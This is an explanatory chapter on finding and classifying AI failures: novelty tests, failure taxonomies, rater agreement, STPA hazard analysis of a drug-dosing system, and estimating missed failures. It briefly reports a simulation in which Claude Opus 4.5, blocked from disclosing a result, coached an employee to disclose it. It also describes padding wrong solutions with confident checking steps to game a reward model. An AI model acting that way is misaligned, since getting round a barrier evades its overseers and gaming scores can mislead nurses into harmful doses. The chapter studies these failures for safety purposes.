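An AI model has no line of code that a developer can change to settle whether two failures share a cause. OpenAI says it responded to more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute with product changes, changes to policy enforcement and further training of its classifiers. None of these isolates a cause as neatly as a small code patch does.

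Testers therefore often group failures by the meaning of the prompts or answers, using embeddings as GPTrace does. They can also calculate a novelty score, the distance from a failure to the nearest known one:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \min_{r \in R} \mathrm{dist}\big(e(x), e(r)\big),$$

where $R$ is a collection of known failures and $e$ gives the embedding. Adding examples to $R$ can only lower the score, so a failure may look new against a small collection and familiar against a large one.

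Wei and colleagues measured novelty as distance from their starting prompts and from patterns in public benchmarks. Experts also rated each vulnerability's novelty from 1 to 10 against benchmarks and public reports. The researchers counted 12 of their 47 vulnerabilities as novel. When they removed the requirement that prompts be diverse, the search found 39, of which 6 were novel. However, part of their detector scores answers by similarity to known vulnerabilities. Unfamiliar failures score low on that part and have to be detected by keywords or odd behaviour, so the search may have missed some of the most novel ones.

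A high novelty score doesn't make an attack useful either. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce novel attacks that don't work.

The more basic problem is that failures can differ widely in wording and still have the same cause. In the attacks on process reward models, for example, empty filler and plausible checking steps share little wording, but both raised a solution's average score by the same arithmetic.

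Failures that look alike can also have different causes. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent whose call to an outside tool fails. The agent may have made up an argument, the tool may be offline, or the tool may have returned garbled data that the agent didn't check. The largest cluster in the paper's data was failures that occurred while agents were carrying out actions, and 771 of these came from the code-hosting site GitHub. In 61% of those 771, the main cause lay outside the agent. The researchers looked for fixes in a sample of 50 and found 17. Ten of those 17 failures had outside causes, and all ten were fixed outside the agent. Developers fixed four of the other seven in the agent itself. A tester who grouped these failures by symptom would send many of them to the wrong team.

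### Four tests of novelty

Four tests provide better evidence than distance alone. We can try them on the simulated office where Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't send evidence of a misleading safety result outside the company, so it coached a junior employee to disclose it.

*No entry in a named reference list covers the failure.* Whether a failure meets this test depends on the list. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures into 12 types, including "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what its user delegated. That type easily covers the coaching. A narrower entry for whistleblowing, defined as a model disclosing wrongdoing without permission, doesn't quite cover it, because the employee made the disclosure. Anyone claiming that a failure is new therefore needs to name the list and its version.

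*Existing safeguards and tests would have missed it.* The coaching meets this criterion. The researchers' automated count covered only disclosures by the model itself, so a run where the model acted only through the employee would have counted as clean. A tester should repeat the existing tests before concluding that they would miss a failure, because they can also miss a familiar one by chance.

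*Repairing the known types leaves the failure in place.* This test applies the idea behind the cxxfilt experiment to AI models. In the simulation, blocking direct disclosure didn't prevent the coaching and may even have prompted it. But that was a single run, and the blocking was done by a barrier around the model. A stronger test would train the model itself not to disclose confidential information and then rerun the scenario.

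Even then, the result would be harder to interpret than it is for software. Retraining KataGo on some versions of the cyclic attack left it vulnerable to other versions that a Go player would recognise as the same trick. A failure that survives a repair may therefore be an old type that the repair only partly fixed. If the training made the model refuse nearly everything, a failure may also disappear despite being a separate type, much as an overly broad software patch (a "superman patch") stops unrelated crashes.

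*A description written from some cases predicts new ones.* A tester might write, "When a model cannot report wrongdoing itself, it prepares a sympathetic person to do so." Someone else could then write 20 new scenarios that fit this description, set in hospitals or banks, and 20 similar ones in which the model has no sympathetic person available at first. If the model tried to recruit someone in nine of the first 20 and one of the other 20, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers did not count how often the coaching recurred, so it remains a candidate type.

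Prediction seems the most important of these tests, because a group of failures that predicts no new cases is not a failure type. But prediction alone can't show that a type is new, because known types also predict new cases. The tests can also give conflicting results. For example, a new version of the cyclic attack fits an existing description but still works after the existing repair. KataGo's developer has to treat it as an open problem, while someone counting failure types shouldn't count it as a new type.

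### Choosing a reference list

Published taxonomies are the most convenient lists, but they differ greatly in scope. Li, Bahsoon and Chen compared their 65 types with MAST, an earlier list of 14 ways in which teams of AI agents fail. By their mapping, 63% of their failures from GitHub and 67% of those from research papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. Someone using MAST as the reference list could call about two thirds of these failures new, although many were ordinary problems such as an unavailable service.

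It can also be hard to tell whether a list covers a failure. When the researchers examined 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST did not cover 39 of them. The earlier mapping between types had left 33 uncovered, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50.

Broad lists have the opposite problem, because if the types are broad enough, every failure will fit one of them and none will count as new. Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked their 12 types against 23 incidents that their original search had missed, and all 23 fitted. This shows that the list is comprehensive, but its breadth makes that easier to achieve. "Boundary violation" covers 261 of their 695 incidents, including an image editor that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot and an agent that bought eggs when its user had asked it to find cheap ones. An engineer would look for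 different causes in these two cases and fix them differently.

Incident databases record individual events, which makes them better for checking whether something has happened before, but their coverage is patchy. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared the incidents with "agent" in the title from the two main public databases, AIAAIC (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505 records). One had 20 such incidents and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. Not finding a failure in one database is therefore weak evidence that it is new. Both databases also depend on public reports, so they miss failures that companies catch privately.

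A company's own register can include those failures and record them in more detail. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team records the system, the imagined user or attacker, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. Where possible, the team links the techniques to public lists kept by the research organisation MITRE. Recording these details in separate fields lets the team identify which part of a failure is new. In one case, a model that usually refused dangerous requests in text often complied when the same kind of request was written on an image. The impact was familiar, but the way of causing it might have been a new entry in the register.

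A failure can be new to the tester without being new to the field. For example, adaptive stress testing found a coordination problem in ACAS X that the developers were already working on. A company deciding what to repair only needs to check whether the failure is in its own register. Before claiming that a search discovered something nobody knew, a tester needs to check public lists and, ideally, talk to the system's developers. A competitor may still have recorded the failure privately, so testers can usually claim only that it was "not previously reported".

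### How well people agree

All of these judgements depend on people sorting failures consistently. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters most for uncommon types. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), two sets of labels for a type named "the drift" matched in 94% of cases, but kappa was only 0.32. Chance alone would have produced agreement of about 91%, because nearly every label was "no".

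People agree well on a few broad categories. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports that engineers reached a kappa of 0.89 when they sorted failures of AI computing services into four kinds of cause. Longer lists are harder to apply. In early trials of what became the 65-type list, kappa was about 0.3 to 0.4. After Li, Bahsoon and Chen rewrote their rules, two people reached 0.65 on failures from GitHub and 0.72 on those from papers.

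A short list of categories doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted 536 failures of multi-agent systems using four categories that could overlap. All three chose the same combination in only 52% of cases, and they had the most trouble with the boundary of the category for repeated or stalled progress.

How reliably people sort failures also depends on what they are asked. Three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent transcripts for *ATBench* (2026). They matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm could follow, but only 60% to 72% of the time on how the agent had failed. This makes discovery harder, because how a system fails usually defines a new type. AI models cannot yet replace human sorters. The best model tested matched the final label for how the agent failed in 16.5% of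 cases. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise found that models were unreliable at sorting whole transcripts, especially into narrow types.

High agreement deserves some caution. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report kappas of 0.74 to 0.93 for their 12 types, but the two people who measured agreement had already revised the definitions together through more than 16 rounds. Outsiders with only the written definitions might agree less. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement on 20 incidents, but with so few, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%. People can also agree perfectly on symptoms while mixing up causes. Before announcing a new type, a tester should at least have two people independently try to place the failure in the existing list.

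### Provisional and stable categories

There is a good case for treating every failure category as provisional. Adversarial examples looked like one type of failure for six years before researchers showed that they had at least two causes. Even for software, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* says that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective. Failure types also depend on what engineers can do about them. Li, Bahsoon and Chen put similar failures into separate types when their cause, diagnosis or repair differed, so a new repair method could justify splitting an existing type.

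But failure types can't be counted reliably if their definitions keep changing. If a company splits one category into two, its number of failure types goes up even though its system hasn't changed, and any estimate based on that number changes too. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, identifies each crash by its kind of error and up to three function names. The paper acknowledges that this can count one bug several times, and says the choice "favors stability over root-cause identification". Working out every root cause by hand would be impractical, and a rule that gives everyone the same answer at least allows a fair comparison between models.

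Testers can meet both needs by keeping the list unchanged during each count and revising it between counts. Li, Bahsoon and Chen re-sorted their old records after every change to the list. They then froze the list and applied it to 69 failures from later papers. It covered 68 of them, and the remaining failure, which they call "context collapse", became a candidate for the next version.

Their rule for adding a type during development was stricter and required several records of the same mechanism. This keeps one-off failures out of the list of types, but the second record of a dangerous failure may be a real accident. It seems safer to keep a visible list of unmatched failures, with full transcripts, and to investigate the most serious ones after a single occurrence.

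## Turning a failure type into a hazard

A confirmed failure type shows engineers how and when part of a system fails, but not who could get hurt. General Motors knew about the Cobalt's stalling for years without recognizing the danger. Safety engineers have long had methods for tracing how a design could lead to harm. These methods start from drawings and design documents and need no search.

### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

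The loss of Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas describe, shows how the main methods differ. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the landing legs detected touchdown, but the sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software treated a false signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

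In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team combines each quantity in the design with a list of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, and other than. For example, the flow in a pipe gives "no flow" and "reverse flow". Teams that study control software add words such as "early" and "late". The team then works out what could cause each deviation and what would follow. For the lander, an "early touchdown signal" would stop the engines in mid-air, and someone who knew about the legs could have identified the cause. Because the team looks for departures from the designers' intentions, HAZOP is weaker when the intention itself is at fault. For example, the anti-theft device that stranded rental cars on the Washington ferries did exactly what its designers intended.

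In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a system part by part and list the ways each part can fail, with causes and effects. They rate each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to set priorities. On scales of 1 to 10, a failure rated 9, 2 and 5 gets a priority of 90, and so does a much milder one rated 3, 6 and 5. The lander's sensors had not broken, so a table of broken parts could easily have left them out. Analyzing parts one at a time can also hide the connections between them. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft battery that malfunctioned in 2013. Fans and valves should have cleared the smoke, but the same malfunction cut off power to the system that controlled them.

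System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, treats safety as a problem of control. It has four steps, shown here for the lander:

1. *Losses and hazards.* Name what must not be lost, then the states of the whole system that could lead to losing it. Here the loss is the mission, and the hazard is a lander that descends too fast. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint: the lander must stay below a safe speed near the ground.
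2. *Control structure.* Draw what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. The software controls the engines and gets feedback from the leg sensors.
3. *Unsafe control actions.* Check each command for four problems. It may be missing when needed, cause a hazard when given, come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Shutting down the engines above the ground is an unsafe action.
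4. *Loss scenarios.* Explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on the way. A controller acts on a representation of the thing it controls, called its process model. The false signals made the lander's process model wrong.

An analyst can find a hazard this way even when no part breaks. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists flawed assumptions and missing requirements among the causes that analysts can anticipate with the method.

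STPA takes a lot of work, however. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios, because each action can be unsafe in four ways and each unsafe action has four types of scenario. Their software uses a language model to draft these, and an engineer discards the wrong ones.

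### A worked example: padded solutions in a dosing system

STPA can also start from a search result. Shihab and Afrin found that adding high-scoring steps to a wrong solution can raise its average score above that of the correct one. This harms nobody by itself, and it isn't a hazard in STPA's sense because it describes a single component. The analysis therefore needs a whole system that contains the component.

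Suppose a company sells hospitals a system that calculates drug doses. For each request, a language model called the solver writes eight step-by-step solutions. A reward model scores every step, and a short program called the selector displays the solution with the highest average score. The company also uses the scores to train new versions of the solver.

The loss is a patient's injury or death. The hazard is that the dosing system displays a wrong dose as its answer. This leads to the loss if, for instance, a nurse gives the dose without recalculating it.

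*Control structure.* The selector is the controller, and its action is to display a solution. The reward model gives the selector feedback, as the leg sensors did for the lander's software. The selector's process model is the single assumption that a solution with a higher average is more likely to be right.

*Unsafe control actions.* Displaying a solution can be unsafe in all four ways:

| Problem | Example |
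|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The selector displays no dose in an emergency |
| Causes a hazard when given | The selector displays a wrong dose although a right one was available |
| Wrong time or order | The selector displays a dose before the reward model has scored every solution |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The selector keeps displaying a dose after a nurse has corrected the patient's weight |

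In this loss scenario, seven of the eight solutions are right, and each has an average score of 0.70. The eighth misplaces a decimal point, adds four confident checking steps and averages 0.75, so the selector displays it. The nurse sees the four checks below the answer and gives the patient ten times the intended dose.

The checking steps are harmful here because they both raise the reward model's score and reassure the nurse. Empty filler could raise the score too, but it would probably make the nurse suspicious.

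*New constraint.* A narrow constraint would be that adding steps to a wrong solution must never raise its rank. Minimum scoring, which uses the lowest step score, satisfies this, but it could still rank a solution higher for leaving out its worst step. A constraint closer to the hazard is that the selector must never display a dose based on the score alone. For example, a separate program could block any dose outside the safe range for the drug and the patient's weight. This would stop the tenfold overdose whatever had raised the score, including tricks that no search has found, but it would not stop a smaller error within the range.

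The analysis also suggests two hazards that the search did not show. One follows from the obvious repair. Shihab and Afrin acknowledge that, under minimum scoring, one step that the reward model wrongly scores low can give a correct solution a low score. If the selector withholds every solution below some threshold, the system may display no dose in an emergency. Their search could not have revealed this because it counted only wrong solutions whose scores had risen.

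The other hazard comes from the company's training program, a second controller that uses the same feedback. It could train the solver to pad its work until, on hard problems, all eight solutions are wrong but score well. The scores on the company's charts would rise while accuracy fell, and the system would stay in service without a reliable measure of its errors. It is not known whether this would happen, because the search only edited finished solutions and never trained a solver. Switching to another reward model might not prevent it, because all the padded solutions that beat the correct ones on the Qwen model also beat them on the RLHFlow model, although the RLHFlow score differences were tiny.

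### Working down from losses and up from behaviour

STPA works down from losses, through a model of the system, to the actions and causes that could produce them, whereas a search works up from inputs and observed behaviour. An analyst using STPA will miss a hazard that involves something the system model omits. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a version that also covers how developers build machine-learning components. The extended version found hazards that the ordinary one missed, but it was more complex and took longer. An analyst who modelled only the dosing system's running service would likewise have missed the hazard from training.

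A search misses failures that its score doesn't measure, but it can find ones that nobody would have spotted in a diagram. An analyst of the dosing system might well list "the selector receives a misleading score" among hundreds of scenarios without suspecting that a few sentences of filler could cause it. The search result gives the analyst a reason to deal with that scenario first and inputs for testing the repair. The analysis can in turn suggest new searches, such as one for correct solutions that minimum scoring rejects.

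The car industry has a standard that brings the two kinds of work together. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because a vehicle's specification or performance is inadequate, even though nothing has broken. A camera system might mistake a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real one. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

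| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| Hazardous | Area 2 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, and to reduce the remaining risk from areas 2 and 3 to an acceptable level. A search that exposes a new hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2. Engineers can then redesign the system so that the scenario is no longer hazardous, which moves it to area 1. Discovery therefore lengthens the list of known hazards before it makes the car safer, so penalizing a safety team for a long list would discourage it from searching.

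### Comparisons between methods

Nobody can easily tell how many hazards an analysis has missed. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that researchers could compare an analysis with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime. They usually compare methods with each other instead.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three safety analysis methods with 21 students in three groups. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which traces a known accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision avoidance), then wrote safety requirements for the software.

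| Method | Share of requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA took the longest but produced the most requirements per minute. This result is only suggestive, because it comes from nine group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so either no two methods produced the same requirement or the researchers counted repeats separately. Either way, the total includes only requirements that some group wrote down, so the experiment can't show what all three methods missed.

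Other comparisons also favour STPA. Teikari, who reviewed the methods for use in nuclear plants, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that older methods had missed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis of an AI system may miss, and observes that leading AI companies don't describe any structured hazard analysis in detail. None of these studies compares STPA with an automated search of the same system, so they don't show how far the two methods' findings overlap.

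### Hazards in an AI tool for hazard analysis

Engineers increasingly use language models for hazard analysis, and these tools can cause harm when they get the analysis wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The tool's controllers include the language model, a program that checks the model's output, and an engineer who can override the check. The hazards the paper identifies include an unlogged call to the model, instructions that change between runs, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the results.

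From these hazards, Tetteh and colleagues derived eight rules for how the tool works and linked each one to the code that enforces it. For example, if errors remain, the tool exports a PDF only after an engineer records a justification. Another 21 rules govern the content of the analysis.

The team then had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of the rules it recovered. With two strong Claude models it recovered 18 of the 21 content rules and all eight machinery rules, while a weaker pair of models recovered 12 content rules and three machinery rules. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because a program counted a rule as recovered if the analysis contained matching words, and a language model used as a cross-check agreed with the program only modestly (a kappa of 0.39). In early runs, the tool also seemed to recover many more rules when it was given the full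 set. This result did not recur when the team removed the randomness from the model's output. In that repeat, the tool mentioned the most machinery hazards when it had no rules.

The counts also can't reveal a hazard that is missing from the team's list. For example, none of the eight machinery rules covers a model that identifies the right verdict and then reports the wrong one, as some of Lynch and colleagues' judge models did.

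### Regression tests, risk registers and safety cases

An organisation that understands a hazard needs to keep that knowledge as its staff and system change. A regression test recreates the conditions of a known failure after each change to check that the failure hasn't returned. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a product built on a language model can change even if nobody edits its code. The supplier may release a new version of the model, or someone may update the documents it draws on.

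For regression testing, it would be better to store the description of the failure type and generate new cases from it. A single padded solution would make a poor test, because a new reward model might score it correctly and fail on others. The company could take 100 correct solutions, change the dose in each, add filler and count how many of the altered versions outrank the originals.

A risk register records the reasoning behind the test. For padding, the entry would name the hazard, the failure type that can cause it, the conditions under which someone gets hurt, the constraint, and the person responsible. It should also list changes that would require reassessing the hazard, such as a new way of combining step scores. A poor analysis produces a poor entry. If General Motors had entered the Cobalt's stalling as a matter of convenience, it would have ranked near the bottom of the list.

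A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three common arguments about advanced AI: the model cannot do serious harm, other measures would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. A search can refute a premise of such an argument. If the safety case for the dosing system assumes that the selector displays a right dose whenever one is available, a single padded solution disproves this. The company then has to weaken its claim or add a safeguard.

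### Company frameworks and the law

Twelve AI companies have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company commits to using red-teaming findings to update its risk models, which describe how each risk could lead to harm. Another was whether it commits to looking for unknown risks. Every company scored 10% or less on both, which means a bare mention at best. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicated that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to find unknown risks.

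This gap is serious because a red team could discover a new route to a catastrophe, and the company could retrain its model to block it, without anyone having to reconsider the safeguards designed on the assumption that no such route existed.

However, the review assesses written commitments, so a company that updates its risk models without promising to do so gets no credit. Its standard is also deliberately demanding. Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, but replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment ended.

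European rules are more explicit about discovery. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. The code calls for model evaluations to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties. This is close to an official request to search for new hazards. But the testing is part of the analysis of risks the developer has already identified, so it is more likely to uncover an unlisted behaviour within a listed risk than an unlisted risk.

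California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate that framework. A company that has promised nothing specific about new findings has little to violate, so the law may discourage companies from making the commitment that Stelling and colleagues found missing.

### Reusing a search after a repair

Training a system on all the failures a search has found fits the system to that search, which is then no longer a fair test of it. Developers will naturally want to run the search again and present its lower success rate as evidence of safety. The improvement may be real, but the lower rate is not reliable evidence of it.

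Suppose a system fails in 1% of uses and the search can find 60% of those failures. Training then removes all the failures the search can find and no others. The search now finds nothing, but the system still fails in 0.4% of uses. The system is safer than before, but a developer who cites the empty search as proof of safety greatly overstates the result. Similarly, a renewed search got past KataGo's defence against the cyclic attack.

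Shihab and Afrin's results show how much the evidence that a repair worked can depend on the test. In their first repair, they trained the Qwen model on exploits from their full set of problems, then ran a new search on the same set. The number of exploits fell from 44 to one, and the largest gain fell from 0.294 to 0.0012. When they trained on half the problems and searched the other half, they again found one exploit, with a gain of 0.0092. A later test used measures fixed in advance and matched searches before and after the repair. In that test, the worst remaining attack kept up to about two thirds of the original maximum gain, although the earlier results had suggested a nearly complete repair. The training method had also changed, so the stricter test may not explain the whole difference.

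All these searches used the same kinds of edit. Shihab and Afrin also tried padding worded in ways they had never used in training. It produced few exploits after the repair, but it had worked on only 3.7% of problems beforehand, so the test couldn't show much about whether the repair extends to new wording.

A search can also find nothing because the test is broken. When Shihab and Afrin tried to test a third reward model, Skywork-o1, their program couldn't read its step scores and returned zero every time. They excluded the run from their evidence, but someone who saw only the final count might have mistaken it for perfect robustness. To guard against this, testers can run the same search on a version of the system with a known failure and confirm that the search finds it.

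Developers can get better evidence by keeping some findings out of training. Withholding a whole group of related failures is a harder test than withholding every tenth prompt at random, because the training set may contain near-copies of the randomly withheld prompts. For the dosing system, the company could train on convincing checking steps and test on empty filler. Even these cases lose their value if the company tries several repairs and keeps the one that does best on them, because it has fitted the repair to the test. It then needs a new search by people who did not make the repair, using a different method and judge. They need to be free to adapt the search to the repaired system.

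Withholding findings from training leaves known failures in place, which few people would accept for a tenfold overdose. A company could test the model on the withheld failures and use a filter outside the model to block them in service. It could also train on all the findings before release, but it would then need to search the final version again, because the last round of training may have introduced new failures.

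## Estimating what the search has missed

A search usually stops before it has found everything. The bounds Shihab and Afrin derived from archive coverage apply only to the kinds of input listed in their grid. Another approach counts how often each failure type has appeared and uses the rarest types to estimate the chance of encountering a new type.

### Tests as a sample of species

Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest find some species hundreds of times and others once, and must judge how much they have missed. Böhme treats software testing as a survey of this kind. Each test corresponds to one insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about the outcome, such as the path the program took through its code or the type of failure. Böhme hypothesizes that the rare species in a sample carry almost all the information about the species missing from it.

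The standard calculation is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Let $f_1$ be the number of types that appeared exactly once in $n$ tests, known as singletons. Then

$$\text{estimated discovery probability} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If 10,000 tests produce 12 singletons, the estimate is 0.12%, or about one new type in every 833 tests.

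To see why this works, take one of the 10,000 tests at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet. Its result would be new to the other 9,999 only if its type appeared nowhere else, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 tests. More formally, if type $i$ turns up with probability $p_i$ on each test, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{discovery probability}] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

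The first sum exceeds the second by between 0 and $1/n$, so on average the estimate is slightly too high. The tester doesn't need to know how many types exist or how common they are, but the tests must be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

A single estimate can still be well off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, the error is no more than

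$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 tests and 95% confidence, this comes to about 5.1 percentage points, so the formula guarantees only that the discovery probability is below about 5.2%. Reducing the margin to 0.12 points would take about 18 million tests. The margin is this wide because the formula covers every possible distribution. The typical error is much smaller, but a tester who reports 0.12% as a guaranteed limit still claims far more than the formula supports.

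Fuzzers can run that many tests. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and counted paths through the code as species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million tests there were 447 singletons, which gives a discovery probability of 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million tests there were 95 singletons, which gives a probability of about 0.8 in a million. The next new path would then take about 15 minutes to find, up from a minute and a half at 12 hours.

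AFL's own display would have led a user to the opposite conclusion. It shows the time since the last new path was found. After 12 hours of fuzzing, this was almost 18 minutes, and after 24 hours it was 31 seconds. This figure depends on a single event and can change by a factor of thousands within seconds.

Estimating how many types remain is harder than estimating the chance of finding one. A common formula estimates the number of missing types as $f_1^2 / 2f_2$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. After 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen exactly twice. The formula gives another 1,427, for an estimated total of 6,371. After the full week AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was apparently too high by almost 1,000.

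These figures apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate from its starting files. For example, a low discovery probability for simulated landings on dry runways gives no information about landings on flooded ones.

### From new code to new bugs

The libjpeg-turbo campaign produced no crashes, so Böhme had no failures to count and counted paths instead. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain how such counts relate to undiscovered bugs:

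$$\text{residual risk} \leq \text{discovery probability} \leq \text{expected number of new elements}.$$

Residual risk is the chance that the next test triggers a bug not yet found. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test reveals anything new, either a bug or a piece of code that no earlier test has run. The expected number of discoveries is the average number of new things the next test reveals. Suppose the next test has a 1% chance of entering an unexplored part of the program, where it would run 50 new blocks of code, and one in ten such tests would crash the program. The residual risk is then 0.1%, the discovery probability is 1%, and the expected number of new blocks is 0.5.

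When each test can cover many blocks, dividing the singletons by the number of tests estimates the expected number of new blocks, which can exceed 1. Lee and Böhme illustrate this with an imaginary program in which most runs pass through 20 to 30 blocks, but a rarely used branch leads to paths about 1,000 blocks long.

| Runs so far | Blocks seen once | Good–Turing estimate | Runs that contain such a block | Corrected estimate |
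|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 10.21 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 8.07 | 3 | 0.02 |

The first run makes every block it touches a singleton, so the estimate is 23, which is useless as a probability. The estimate then falls to 0.04, until run 100 takes the long branch and raises it to 10.21. A single run shouldn't change the chance of a discovery that much. The estimate jumps because the blocks on the branch are all reached together, but the simple estimate counts them as a thousand separate discoveries.

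The correction counts the runs that contain at least one singleton, instead of the singletons themselves. Run 100 then adds one to the count, however many new blocks it reaches, and the estimate can never exceed 1. Lee and Böhme adapted this from a method that the statisticians Ma and Chao had based on classical Chinese poems, where several rare characters can appear in one line. The original method needs a record of every block in every run, which is impractical at thousands of runs a second. Lee and Böhme's version keeps only the current groups of singletons that appeared in the same run. When a later run covers a block again, the program removes that block from its group and deletes the group if no blocks are left.

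Lee and Böhme presented the method in April 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. They tested it on eight programs with 24-hour campaigns, each repeated 20 times. To find the true discovery probability at a given moment, they ran as many tests again as had been run so far and counted how many showed something new. The corrected estimate had a median error one-fifth that of Good–Turing. A tester who stopped once the estimate fell below a chosen threshold would have wasted about one-seventh as much time as with Good–Turing. For the database program SQLite, the true probability fell below one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The corrected estimate did so after 7 minutes and Good–Turing after almost 6 hours. For libpng, an image library whose runs are short, the error fell by only 5%.

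Even the corrected figure is a loose upper limit on the chance of finding a bug, because most new code is harmless. In four programs with known bugs, it was roughly 40 to 350 times the actual chance. Engineers can accept an overestimate, although it makes testing look more productive than it is.

The estimate can also be too low. The chain of inequalities holds by definition, because an undiscovered bug counts as something new. But the estimate comes from code coverage, and some bugs, like the flaw in cJSON, can be in code that the fuzzer has already run many times. If a program has only a few blocks and the fuzzer has covered each one a million times, the number of singletons is zero whether or not the program contains such a bug.

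### Searches that learn

Lee and Böhme ran those tests with the fuzzer's learning switched off, so it drew every input from the same distribution. Most of the searches described so far do learn, so their later tests depend on earlier results. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, call the resulting error adaptive bias.

*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates are then substantially too low. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

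One cause is that a fuzzer that learns from its discoveries tends to repeat them, which leaves fewer singletons (blocks reached by only one test). Suppose a fuzzer reaches 50 new blocks one at a time over 10,000 tests. After each discovery it makes copies of the successful input, and most of these reach the same block again. By the end, only the latest discovery may still be a singleton, so the estimate is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. But the fuzzer found a new block in 0.5% of its tests, and if it continues at that pace, the estimate is 50 times too low.

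The residual risk also changes during a campaign. If the program that checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time has a bug behind the last check, a fuzzer that changes one byte per test cannot trigger the bug while all four bytes are wrong. Once the fuzzer has saved a file with three correct bytes, the chance is one in 1,024 per test. The residual risk for the next test is therefore zero at the start of the campaign, even though the fuzzer is likely to find the bug within seconds.

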